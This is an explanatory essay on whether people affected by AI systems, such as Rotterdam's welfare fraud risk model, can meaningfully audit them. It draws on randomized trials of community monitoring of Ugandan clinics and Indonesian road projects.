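# Can affected communities meaningfully audit the AI systems used on them?

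## What it means for affected people to audit an AI system

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to help decide whom to investigate, hire, pay or release from prison. An audit checks such a system against stated criteria, such as whether it predicts accurately or treats men and women alike. Regulators, consultants, academics and journalists carry out most audits. In a community audit, the people affected by the system's use choose the questions, supply the evidence or judge the results. Supporters argue that these people know of harms that outsiders would not think to look for. Sceptics doubt that affected people can find faults in software they never see, or get the faults they do find fixed. Development economists have tested a similar idea for two decades, in trials that asked citizens to monitor clinics, schools and public works.

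The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes the case of Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman in her sixties who lives on welfare in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. The city's fraud team investigated her in 2015 and again in 2021, and found no wrongdoing either time. A machine learning model had selected her for the second investigation, which took more than five months to close and required her to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), officials sent about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation each year, out of some 30,000 recipients.

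To check this model, Ceelie would first have had to know that it existed and that the city had used it on her. External auditors found in 2021 that Rotterdam's residents had no way to know this. She would then have needed her score, the data behind it, and some idea of which facts had raised it. To judge whether the model was at fault, she would also have had to know whether people like her scored higher than others, and whether investigators found more violations among them. If they scored higher but investigators did not find more violations, the city was wrongly flagging such people for investigation. She would also have had to find others in the same position, get records from the city, find someone able to analyse them, and take the results to an official with the power to change the model and some reason to do so.

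### Who is who in an audit

Affected people are those about whom an AI system helps make decisions, whether or not they use it themselves, and often they do not. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, a guide from the auditing group Eticas, give the example of software that screens CVs, where the user is a human resources officer and the affected people may be applicants from ethnic minorities. The vendor is the company that builds or owns the system, and the deployer is the agency or firm that uses it on people. In Rotterdam, the consulting firm Accenture developed the first version of the city's system, and the city, which was always the deployer, took over development in 2018. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of 152 people in and around the auditing field, reports that when something goes wrong, vendors tend to blame deployers for improper use and deployers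 tend to blame vendors for flawed models. Of the respondents, 86% held both responsible.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. An organization can audit itself or hire an auditor, and a regulator, newspaper or charity can also audit it uninvited. Independent auditors usually have less access to the system. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, half of the auditors working without a contract lacked the technical access they needed, while none of the in-house auditors did, though each group had only about a dozen members. In-house auditors, however, seldom publish their results.

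Appealing a single decision differs from auditing the system behind it. Oran, a Rotterdam man who asked journalists not to print his real name, fought a fraud accusation from 2018 to 2021 and won back €6,000. The courts settled whether he had broken the rules, but he still did not know why the city had picked him or whether its selection method was sound.

### Degrees of participation

"Involving the community" can mean almost anything, and it helps to separate four degrees of it.

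At the lowest level, the deployer consults affected people but remains free to ignore them. Most participation in AI goes no further than informing and consulting, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which uses planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. Consultation can also miss the affected people entirely. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to score reports of child neglect, counted six project-specific meetings among its efforts to hear from the community. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an analysis of the county's documents, found that "community" there meant service providers. No official document records what affected families told researchers, in work from 2019, as a point raised, considered or rejected.

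At the next level of involvement, affected people supply evidence. They donate the data an app has collected on them, keep records of decisions, or sit for interviews. When Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, analyzed Rotterdam's model, its reporters first interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated for fraud. Those interviews shaped the profiles the reporters later tested, such as a mother struggling for money, but the reporters still decided what to ask.

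Helping to choose an audit's questions gives affected people significant influence over what it can find. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues argue that an ordinary audit can find only what its auditors thought to test, and they have community members help select the system, form the hypotheses and design the method. But how much community members can do depends on the method. In the researchers' own ranking of methods, volunteers who run planned experiments on an app take part in everything, but they only advise and observe when the audit examines source code.

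At the highest level, affected people have power over the outcome, such as a veto or control of a contract. Examples are easier to find in schools than in software. In El Salvador's Educo program, parents' associations could hire and fire teachers.

Auditors involve affected people far less often than they say they should. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 19 of the 46 auditors who answered the question called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Client confidentiality may explain some of that gap, and the survey was not designed to reach people who run community audits.

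An audit can fairly be called meaningful if it finds something true that matters and the finding can change the system or its use. More participation alone does not meet this test. The true finding may be that a suspicion was mistaken. Audits commonly fail the second part of the test. Four in five of the surveyed auditors had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from the organization to fix what they found. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and concluded that evaluation alone does not make the builders and operators of a system answerable for it. They also warn that audits can give false assurance, which leaves affected people worse off than before.

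Rotterdam is an awkward case for the test. The journalists' findings were true and serious, but the city had paused the model in 2021, two years before they published, so they could influence only its replacement. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, a government auditor, had already criticized the model, and the city says its own checks had found bias it could not remove.

### What an auditor can get hold of

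What affected people can learn from an audit depends on the information they can see. At a minimum, they may have only the decisions made about them. Oran asked the city for his file and waited five months. It showed that he had scored in the top 15 percent, partly because of his postcode and a history of depression. It also showed that the model had not selected him for investigation; officials had chosen to investigate a group of single men. A personal file can expose wrong data and wrong assumptions, but people need to compare their scores to find a pattern.

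With black-box access, an auditor can repeatedly query a system with cases of her choice and see the results. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, and regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit because the results come from the system in use. Ceelie got a version of it when the journalists built a public reconstruction of the Rotterdam model. The score started at 0.3483 for an imaginary average person. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised it to 0.4174, and entering her twenty years in the same house lowered it to 0.3891. Her address outside the centre raised it above 0.4 again, and changing "male" to "female" raised it to 0.5123. With her divorce added, she finished at 0.643, which the city counted as high risk. In this kind of model, the size of each change depends on the other answers, so changing "male" to "female" would not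 have the same effect in every case. Queries also can't show what the developers intended or whom the deployer has actually investigated. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than this kind of access.

Records of many decisions fill part of that gap. With them an auditor can ask whether the system flags two groups at the same rate:

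P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

The difference may have an innocent explanation if one group does break the rules more often. A sharper comparison looks only at people who had done nothing wrong:

P(flagged | woman, nothing wrong) = P(flagged | man, nothing wrong)

This requires the results of investigations, including investigations of some people the system had not flagged. Deployers rarely hand over such records. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked for referral and outcome rates, by protected characteristic, for benefit claims that AI models had sent for investigation. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no rates and stated that the benefits department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that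 the department was testing a model to help choose claims for review, with staff making all decisions. The two statements are compatible, but a claimant under review cannot learn from either of them how the model treats people like her.

Records can also mislead if the deployer has cut them down or made them less precise to protect privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two systems and found that these precautions could greatly increase errors in even simple comparisons between groups.

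The fullest access includes the model and its training data. In Rotterdam, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Nothing else differed, so any gap in scores came from gender. They repeated this kind of test across all 315 variables. But they could not establish whether the city wrongly flagged women more often than men, because it withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds. An auditor with only a list of decisions and outcomes could have answered that question without the model. The kinds of access therefore can't simply be ranked from worse to better, and a community should decide what it wants to know before it spends years asking for source code.

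Auditing a government algorithm from outside can take years. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries and needed nearly two years to gather their materials. Only Rotterdam shared its code, and the training data came by accident, inside a file of charts. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the model's first use and a full public picture of it. Cities can also give partial access, as Amsterdam later did when it ran the journalists' tests on its own records and returned the totals. Public registers of government algorithms should save people some of this work, but *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found the entries in the Dutch register too abstract to mean much to outsiders.

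### The long route and the short route

In the development sector, "social accountability" means citizens' efforts to make service providers answer for their performance by means other than elections. One form is community monitoring, in which residents track a local service and press its staff to improve. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2004* (2004) gave the best-known rationale for the approach, comparing public services with buying a sandwich. The buyer pays the seller directly, can see whether the sandwich has been provided, and can shop elsewhere if it is bad. A patient at a state clinic has little of this power. She can press politicians to press the clinic, which is the "long route", or press the clinic herself, which is the "short route". Since the long route often fails poor people, the Bank argued for strengthening the short one, and reasoned that clients make good monitors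 because they are there when the service is delivered.

The same document contains two warnings. Households in Bangladesh drank from new wells that nobody had arranged to test, and they did not detect the arsenic because they could not taste it. Most people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh knew that their public services were dismal and that everyone else knew it too, but they still did not feel free to complain.

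Both warnings also apply to AI. A welfare recipient, like a patient, depends on a provider she cannot easily leave, and in both cases the proposal is to improve the provider's behavior through information and organized pressure. The trials measured whether providers improved and suggest five conditions for success, whereas the evidence on AI audits comes mostly from single cases.

AI systems differ from village clinics in ways that make them harder to audit and correct. Villagers can see that a nurse is absent, but nobody can see a model's false positive rate. Villagers also share one clinic and often know one another, while the people a model flags are scattered across a city. A nurse can choose to come to work, but a caseworker cannot retrain a model and may have to go through a vendor to reach someone who can. Other differences make AI easier to audit and correct. Staff may behave well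 only while someone is watching, but an auditor with query access can run the same case through a model a thousand times, and one correction to the software reaches everybody at once. Affected people in some countries can also go to court. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that a South African think tank and the campaign #PayTheGrants persuaded the High Court to declare the automated vetting for a social grant unconstitutional, though the government has appealed.

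### How to read a trial

The World Bank's report also describes a success in Uganda, where only 13 percent of the non-salary money for primary schools was reaching them. After the government began publishing the transfers in newspapers, the share rose above 80 percent. Publicity may have caused the rise, but a government willing to publish such figures may well have been tightening its accounts in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

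A randomized trial can test whether a program caused a change. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) randomly chose which of 187 Ugandan health centers would receive a program of information and community meetings. Richer villages and more motivated nurses were therefore no more likely to be in one group than the other. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the program is the likely cause.

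The usual result is an average effect, which is the mean outcome in places with the program minus the mean in places without it. The effect in any one place may differ from this average. An average of zero may mean that the program had no effect anywhere, or that some clinics improved while others got worse. Researchers therefore also look at subgroups, but if they test many, one may show an effect by chance.

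Researchers often combine several measures, such as waiting times and courtesy, into an index whose points have no natural meaning, so they report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of scores lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.2 SD, which is conventionally considered small, would lift a clinic from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. When a result is "not statistically significant", chance could easily account for it. A small trial with such a result may still have missed a sizeable effect, which is much less likely in a large trial with precise estimates.

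## Uganda's clinics: two trials of the same idea

Both the most encouraging trial of community monitoring and one of the largest disappointing ones took place in Uganda's rural clinics. In 2005 the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested a program of report cards and village meetings. In *Power to the People* (2009), they reported that deaths among young children fell by a third within a year. About ten years later a group of charities ran a close copy of the program, called ACT Health, at many more clinics. Raffler and colleagues evaluated it and found no effect on child deaths.

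### Report cards and a contract

Björkman and Svensson worked with 50 public dispensaries, the lowest tier of Uganda's health service at which patients see professional staff. Björkman Nyqvist (the Björkman of the 2009 article), de Walque and Svensson (2017) describe these clinics in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*. About half the staff were absent on a typical day. Patients waited around two hours, and only four in ten said that anyone had used equipment of any kind at their last visit. A local committee was supposed to watch over each dispensary but could not punish anyone. Sub-district officials could reprimand staff, but only the district could dismiss them, and inspections were rare.

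The people in charge of the dispensaries gave a different account. On average, they put the wait at two minutes. They complained of shortages of money, staff and drugs, but never listed shirking or mistreatment of patients among their problems. Patients knew how long they had waited, but had no way to know how often the nurse was away on other days or whether the next dispensary was any better.

The researchers filled that gap with a report card for each dispensary. They surveyed the clinic and about 100 households around it, and summarized the results under headings such as use, access, staff absence and how staff dealt with patients. They compared these figures with those of other clinics and the national standard. Posters conveyed the same information to people who could not read.

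Half of the 50 dispensaries, chosen at random, received the cards and five days of meetings run by local community organizations. Residents met first, over two afternoons, with more than 150 people attending on an average day. The organizers had invited about 100 people from different groups, including the young, the old, women and disabled people, so that a few local notables would not dominate. The residents heard the results, split into smaller groups, scored the clinic from 0 to 100 and listed what they wanted changed. The staff met separately for half a day, saw the same results, scored themselves and made their own list.

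Representatives of the residents then met the staff for another half day, using role plays to ease tension over awkward subjects. Together they wrote an action plan, or "community contract", which set out what needed doing, how, when and by whom. About six months later the organizers returned for a one-day review. For the rest of the year the residents had no help from the organizers and could enforce the contract only through praise and disapproval.

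Residents thus judged the evidence and helped choose the remedies, but researchers decided what to measure and collected the data for the cards. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary from a network of economists who run randomized trials, puts the program's cost at about $10,000 per clinic over four years, mostly for collecting that data.

After a year, the dispensaries with the program treated about 130 more outpatients a month than the others, an increase of 20 percent. Staff absence was 13 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 47 percent. Waits were about 12 minutes shorter, and drugs ran out less often even though more patients were coming. Infants' weight for their age was 0.14 standard deviations higher, measured against an international reference group. In the program areas, 97 of every 1,000 children born died before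 the age of five, compared with 144 in the comparison areas, a reduction of 33 percent.

J-PAL reports that these gains were smaller in ethnically mixed communities and in those with more income inequality. Residents there monitored the staff less, and fewer women came to the clinic for prenatal care or to give birth.

The figure for child deaths is also less reliable than it looks. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues later put it at about 1.1 fewer deaths a year among the households surveyed in each community, or about 28 across all 25 communities. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 103 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to about 3 more.

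### Re-running the numbers

Because so many people cited the trial, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a grant-making organization, paid two Harvard researchers to check it. They obtained the data and code from Björkman and Svensson, and *Power to the people?* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira 2016) reproduced nearly every estimate. The exceptions were some averages of standardized effects, which Björkman and Svensson had already found to be miscalculated. With the correction, the effect on an index of monitoring tools, such as suggestion boxes and posters on patients' rights, dropped from 2.55 to 0.68 standard deviations but was still positive and statistically significant.

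Donato and Garcia Mosqueira then looked for other reasons why the program areas might have done better. Greater wealth could have been one, but schooling and housing quality were similar in both groups before the program began. Björkman and Svensson had also credited the program with higher vaccination rates, using only figures from after the program. In the survey from before it, Donato and Garcia Mosqueira found that 77 percent of children in the program areas already had the right doses against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, compared with 68 percent in the other areas. When they compared the change in each group over time, they found no measurable effect on vaccination among the youngest children.

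There was a similar problem with the organizations that ran the meetings. They did health work, and before the trial they were already active in 64 percent of the program communities and 48 percent of the others. When Donato and Garcia Mosqueira adjusted for this, the estimated reduction in child deaths shrank by about 15 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Björkman and Svensson objected that random assignment should balance such differences. It does on average, but with only 25 communities in each group a lopsided draw is quite possible, and adjusting for one is standard practice. Still, the change in the estimate was modest, and it lost significance largely because it had been barely significant before the adjustment.

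The survey has a flaw that can't be repaired. Interviewers asked about child deaths only in households with a living child under five, and 42 percent of households had none. If a family's only young child had died, the survey didn't record the death. Nothing suggests that this happened more often in one group than in the other, but it further reduces an already small count of deaths.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira also noticed that staff could have put up four of the six items in Björkman and Svensson's monitoring index without any prompting from residents: suggestion boxes, numbered waiting cards and two kinds of poster. The other two came from households. In program areas, the share of residents who said their local council had discussed the clinic was 13 percentage points higher than the 33 percent elsewhere, and slightly more residents knew what the clinic's management committee was for.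 Clinics where these two measures had risen more also had larger increases in patient numbers and larger falls in child deaths. So there is some evidence that residents were active, though less than the full index implies.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira concluded that the program changed how staff behaved and how many people used the clinics, but that its effects on health were less certain. They kept this conclusion in a later version of the work, *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (2018).

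### Did it last, and did the cards matter?

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues returned to the 50 dispensaries in 2009. Since the first meetings, the organizers had held only a few short follow-ups, for a total of ten days in four years, and nobody had produced new report cards. Between 2006 and 2009, children under five in the program areas were 23 percent less likely to die than those elsewhere, compared with 26 percent in the first year. Infants were 28 percent less likely to die, though that estimate was less precise. These figures compare deaths per year of childhood observed, whereas the better-known 33 percent compares the chance of dying before the age of five. Infants were again heavier for their age, and women received better care before and after giving birth, but waiting times and the use of equipment no longer differed between the two groups.

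Four more years of data make it unlikely that the first result came from one unusual year. But they aren't a second trial, because they came from the same 25 program communities. If the original random assignment had happened to pick places where children were already healthier, those children would probably have stayed healthier. No one can check whether this happened, because child deaths weren't measured before the program.

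In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether communities need the report cards. In 2007 they held the same meetings, but without figures on performance, at 13 of 25 new dispensaries in the same districts. This time little changed. Infant deaths were nearly the same in both groups, and the clinics with meetings saw fewer outpatients and delivered fewer babies than those without.

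The written contracts suggest why. Meetings with and without report cards drew similar numbers of people, and each produced about 13 promised actions. But where people had seen a report card, 88 percent of the actions were things staff or residents could do themselves, such as turning up to work, keeping to opening hours and cutting waits. Without a card, the share was 50 percent, and the rest involved asking others for help, usually higher authorities or charities that might send money or medicines. Clinics whose contracts had more local actions also gained more patients.

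This account of how information can help is persuasive. People who don't know how a service performs tend to accept the staff's explanation that everything is in short supply and join them in petitioning a ministry, but if they know that half the staff are absent, they can ask where those workers are.

The comparison is still weaker than a proper test. The researchers did not randomly decide which clinics got cards and which got meetings alone. They ran one trial in 2005 and another, with different clinics, in 2007. With 25 dispensaries, the later trial could reliably have detected only a cut in child deaths of about 40 percent or more. For deaths under five, the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a difference is somewhat stronger for infant deaths and strong for outpatient visits.

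### ACT Health

The charities behind ACT Health, led by GOAL Uganda, followed the original program as closely as they could. They made report cards for each health center, met separately with residents and staff, and then brought the two groups together to write a "social contract". On average, 100 people attended the residents' meetings, and 50 residents and four staff attended the joint ones. Facilitators returned every six months, which was more follow-up than the original program had.

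The full study covered 376 health centers in 16 districts. Half received only parts of the program, so the main analysis compares centers that had all of it with centers that had none. That leaves 187 centers and 7,288 households. Interviewers visited them before the program and again about 20 months after it started. The interviewers worked separately from the charities and did not know which centers were in the program. They also made unannounced visits to count staff and inspect drug stocks.

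Raffler and colleagues found that two outcomes improved, treatment quality by 0.070 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.077. Effects that size would move a center from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Patients were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have had privacy during their last examination and 2.3 points more likely to have had the diagnosis clearly explained. Centers were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs.

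Without the result for drugs, the effect on quality is no longer statistically significant. That result may also be the most useful of the changes. Clinics ran out of drugs partly because staff ordered late, and partly because some of them stole the stock and sold it, which 88 percent of households regarded as an important cause of poor care. Staff can stop both without waiting for the government to send anything.

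Nothing else improved. Residents did not monitor or use their clinics more, their health was no better, and no fewer of their children died. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects on monitoring, use and health. Staff did not feel more watched by residents either, though that estimate is less precise. The program areas did worse on two measures. Residents were less confident that they would find out if health workers made no effort, and staff thought residents were less likely to notice an absence.

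### Three ways a meeting could improve a clinic

To make sense of this pattern, Raffler and colleagues distinguish three channels through which such a program might work.

The mechanism most people have in mind is citizen pressure. Residents learn that their clinic is worse than others and that their neighbors know it too, and they press the staff to improve. If that happens, surveys should show more monitoring and complaints, followed by better care.

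A program can also improve health by getting more people to use the clinic, even if the staff do nothing differently. The meetings may remind people that the clinic exists or make them trust it more, so that a mother takes her sick child there instead of to a traditional healer.

The program may also act directly on the staff, who try harder because they see their own figures beside the district average or feel watched. Care would then improve without any pressure from residents.

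The ACT Health results fit the direct effect. Care improved slightly, with no sign of more pressure or more patients, and the clearest gains were in things that staff controlled themselves. In the 2005 trial, all three channels may have contributed. Monitoring, patient numbers and staff behavior changed together, so the channels are hard to separate, and the waiting cards and posters could be evidence for either pressure or a direct effect.

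Raffler and colleagues suggest two main reasons why residents did not press clinic staff harder. First, a resident who learns that her clinic is below average still doesn't know whether to blame lazy staff or late deliveries from the capital, and the staff will blame the deliveries. Second, even if she is sure that the staff are at fault, she can't punish them. Fewer than 20 percent of households in the program villages had heard of the meetings, but the researchers doubt that this explains much, because a hundred informed people should be enough to put pressure on a clinic with a handful of staff.

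Local government health officials do have such means. ACT Health gave them no formal part, but the organizers invited them to the meetings and recorded who came. Where officials attended, the effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large, while residents' monitoring was no different. Officials were not assigned to meetings at random, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it cannot establish that attendance caused the difference. The most obvious explanation is that staff behaved better because someone who could discipline them was in the room, but conscientious officials might also attend more meetings and run better districts. This result alone is too weak to justify a policy, but it is a reason to consider inviting the person in charge to a community meeting.

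### Six trials side by side

Raffler and colleagues think the two Ugandan results differ mainly because the country had changed. In 2004, about 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five; by 2014, 59 did. They argue that where many children die of things a basic clinic can treat, getting more families to visit one saves lives, but once most sick people already go to a clinic, the same program can achieve less.

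To support this, they compare six trials of similar health programs. Two are the Ugandan trials. A third tested scorecards, action plans and joint meetings in Sierra Leone, and a fourth combined scorecards with monthly community meetings in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The other two come from a single project in Indonesia and Tanzania that encouraged residents to draw up their own plans for improving care for mothers and newborns. The table gives the death rate when each program began and whether the researchers found a statistically significant improvement.

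| Program | Began | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | Citizen pressure | Use of services | Quality of treatment | Child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2015 | 28 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Tanzania | 2015 | 59 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Uganda (ACT Health) | 2014 | 59 | no | no | yes | no |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2016 | 78 | not reported | yes | not reported | no |
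| Uganda (2005 trial) | 2004 | 117 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sierra Leone | 2012 | 145 | no | yes | no | yes |

The pattern is clearest for use of services, which rose in the three places with the highest death rates and in none of the others. Child deaths fell only in the top two. (The entry for Uttar Pradesh is uncertain, because elsewhere in the article Raffler and colleagues credit that program with reducing child deaths.)

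The researchers find the same pattern within ACT Health. At centers where more children had been dying beforehand, the program did reduce deaths and bring in more patients. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because the program and the period are the same. But they split centers by whether the survey had recorded any child deaths. With around 40 households surveyed per center, a single death could put a center in the high-mortality group. They also looked at many subgroups, and added some of the cut-offs for child mortality after registering their plan.

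### Rival explanations

Other figures from the same studies fit the baseline explanation less well. If the original program worked by drawing people away from traditional healers and self-treatment, far fewer people should have been relying on them by 2014 for that explanation to hold. Healers and self-treatment accounted for 36 percent of cases in which people sought some remedy in the comparison areas of the 2005 trial, and 32 percent in the households surveyed before ACT Health. The two surveys counted slightly different things, but the figures suggest that clinics could still have attracted many more patients. Staff attendance also had room to improve, since only 29 percent of staff were present at unannounced visits before ACT Health began.

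The long-run follow-up also weakens the idea that the program's effect depended on a high death rate. In the comparison areas of the 2005 trial, deaths per year of childhood fell by almost half between 2005 and the following years, yet the program's proportional effect barely shrank. Perhaps staff and residents had acquired good habits while conditions were still bad, and kept them.

The records of ACT Health offer little support for scale as an explanation, though practitioners tend to suggest it first. Their argument is that researchers can closely support a program at 25 clinics, but that it weakens when charities run it at a hundred or more. The charities' monitoring found no center where the program had seriously broken down. Awareness was also low in the 2005 trial. About 11 percent of households in the comparison areas said they knew of the program, which can't have reflected much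 real knowledge of it, and the share in program areas was only 4.5 points higher. Attendance at the residents' meetings was lower in ACT Health, but in both programs only a small fraction of the population attended. Such low attendance is common. In Benjamin Olken's trial of Indonesian road projects, only 2 to 3 percent of residents attended the village meetings.

A difference between the report cards may have been more important. The 2005 cards covered staff absence. Raffler and colleagues describe theirs as covering residents' knowledge of their rights, their use of the center, their opinion of its quality and their satisfaction. People can learn from a card like that that their clinic is unpopular without learning what anyone did wrong. If the contrast between contracts written with and without performance figures is any guide, this could matter a good deal, but no one has tested the two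 kinds of card against each other.

Much besides child mortality changed in Uganda between 2004 and 2014. The president set up a special agency to fight drug theft, and the health ministry and United Nations agencies ran national vaccination campaigns. Politics may also have played a part, since in a semi-authoritarian state a crowd complaining about a public clinic can look like opposition to the government. Raffler and colleagues checked whether ACT Health had done better where the ruling party was weak and found that it had not. The effects of the other changes can't be separated from those of falling mortality, because they all happened in the same country over the same decade.

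Chance is the remaining explanation. In a trial with 50 clinics, a fall in child deaths is statistically significant only if the estimated fall is very large, so a small trial that reports a significant fall has probably overestimated it. Before the 2005 trial began, the program communities were also ahead on vaccination and had more community organizations at work. When Raffler and colleagues asked families a second time about children reported to have died in the previous year, they found that a considerable share had died much earlier. Such mistakes would not by themselves favor one group, but they make any count of a single year's deaths unreliable.

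Chance is unlikely to be the full explanation. It would not easily explain why staff absence, patient numbers and drug supplies all improved in the 2005 trial, or why a separate team found fewer child deaths in Sierra Leone. Most plausibly, the original program did some good but reduced child deaths by less than 33 percent, and programs of this kind save more lives where more children are dying. No one knows how much each of these factors contributed to the gap between the two Ugandan trials.

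The evidence for citizen pressure is weaker than the evidence for the programs themselves. Of the five trials in the table that looked for citizen pressure, only the 2005 trial found any, and most of the items in its index were boxes, cards and posters on the clinic walls. In Sierra Leone, children's lives were saved without it. ACT Health gave residents information, a meeting, a written agreement and regular visits from facilitators, but they monitored their clinic no more closely than people who had received nothing.

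## Roads, public works and school buildings: what residents can and cannot check

Construction projects leave physical evidence, so a researcher can compare what officials say they spent with what they built. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken did this for village roads in Indonesia to test whether government auditors or villagers were better at preventing funds from going missing.

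### Digging up the road

The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national program, funded by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road. The team received the money in three installments and had to account for its spending at open village meetings as the project went on.

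A dishonest team had two main ways to steal. It could agree with a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than the truck delivered, and split the extra money. It could also let neighbors work for free, as was customary on community projects, and then bill the project for their wages.

To measure the theft, engineers went to each finished road and dug ten holes, 40 centimeters square, at random points. The depth of each layer, multiplied by the road's length and width, gave the quantity of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers which tasks they had done for pay and at what wage. From all this Olken estimated what the road had really cost, and compared it with the team's accounts:

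missing share ≈ log(reported spending) − log(estimated actual spending)

A gap between two logarithms is close to a percentage gap. Even honest projects lose some material, because sand blows off trucks and gravel sinks between the rocks. Olken's team therefore built four short test roads, compared the materials used with what the engineers could later find, and corrected for the loss. After the correction, about 24 percent of spending was missing on average. This figure depends on the correction, but differences between groups of villages depend on it much less, because the same correction applies to all of them.

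Nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Even in villages with no extra monitoring, the prices in the accounts matched market prices. Anyone can check the price of a load of gravel by asking a supplier, but they would have to dig up the road to check how much was used.

### Auditors against invitations

Olken assigned the treatments at random and announced them after the villages had been awarded funding but before they bought anything. In some subdistricts, every village in the study learned that the government's audit agency was certain to inspect its project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

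The researchers designed the other two treatments to get more villagers involved. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In a third of the villages, the researchers had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each accountability meeting, enough for about half the households. Another third received the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Villagers put the forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read out a summary at the meeting. The researchers assigned the audits separately, so some villages had both an audit and one of these treatments.

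The table shows the change in missing spending on the road, in percentage points, compared with villages that did not receive the treatment.

| Treatment | Materials and unskilled labor together | Materials | Unskilled labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Only two of these effects come close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both just miss it: the audits' effect on the total and the invitations' effect on labor. Olken's other estimates of how much the audits reduced the missing total range from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, so his summary of "about eight" is fair. In villages that were not certain to be audited, 27.7 percent of the money was missing, so audits prevented a little under a third of the loss. They cost about $335 per village and cut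 theft by about $468.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Engineers measured the roads before the final inspections, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit. The effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so village heads probably worried most about how their neighbors would react to the findings. The audits were top-down, but part of their effect came from the villagers.

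Even so, 19 percent of the money was missing in audited villages. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of these villages, but they were usually embarrassing paperwork failures that seldom prove theft, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without competing bids.

Audits also made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Only about 30 percent of all households had such work. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and Olken leans towards the view that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, though he does not regard the matter as settled. Another possible explanation is that officials trusted their relatives to work well under scrutiny. However, relatives tended to get the better-paid positions, and people with many social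 ties, who should be reliable for similar reasons, did not gain jobs in the same way.

### Why villagers protected wages but not materials

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40 percent, and nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers. But the meetings themselves changed little. They became 2.7 percentage points more likely to include discussion of a problem that might involve corruption. Adding comment forms made serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, 1.5 points more likely, but it remained rare. Total missing spending barely changed, because the invitations reduced theft only from wages, and materials cost more than three times as much as unskilled labor.

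Villagers do not seem to have been better informed about stolen wages than about missing materials. When Olken's surveyors asked households how corrupt they thought the project was, their answers tracked inflated prices for materials, but not missing wages or missing quantities. A woman who had worked for free knew that nobody had paid her, but not that the team had billed the project for her labor. Olken considered the explanation that workers know whether they were paid, while nobody can see how much rock lies under a finished road, but he found more support for another.

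Workers did, however, have more to gain from asking, because they could claim the money if the false wage bill came to light. Missing rock harms everyone a little, because the road wears out sooner, but a villager who challenges the team over it takes all the risk and shares the benefit with some 2,500 other adults. Economists call leaving such work to others free-riding. As this explanation predicts, the invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend its meetings. Olken calls this evidence speculative, since villages that hire outsiders may differ in other ways.

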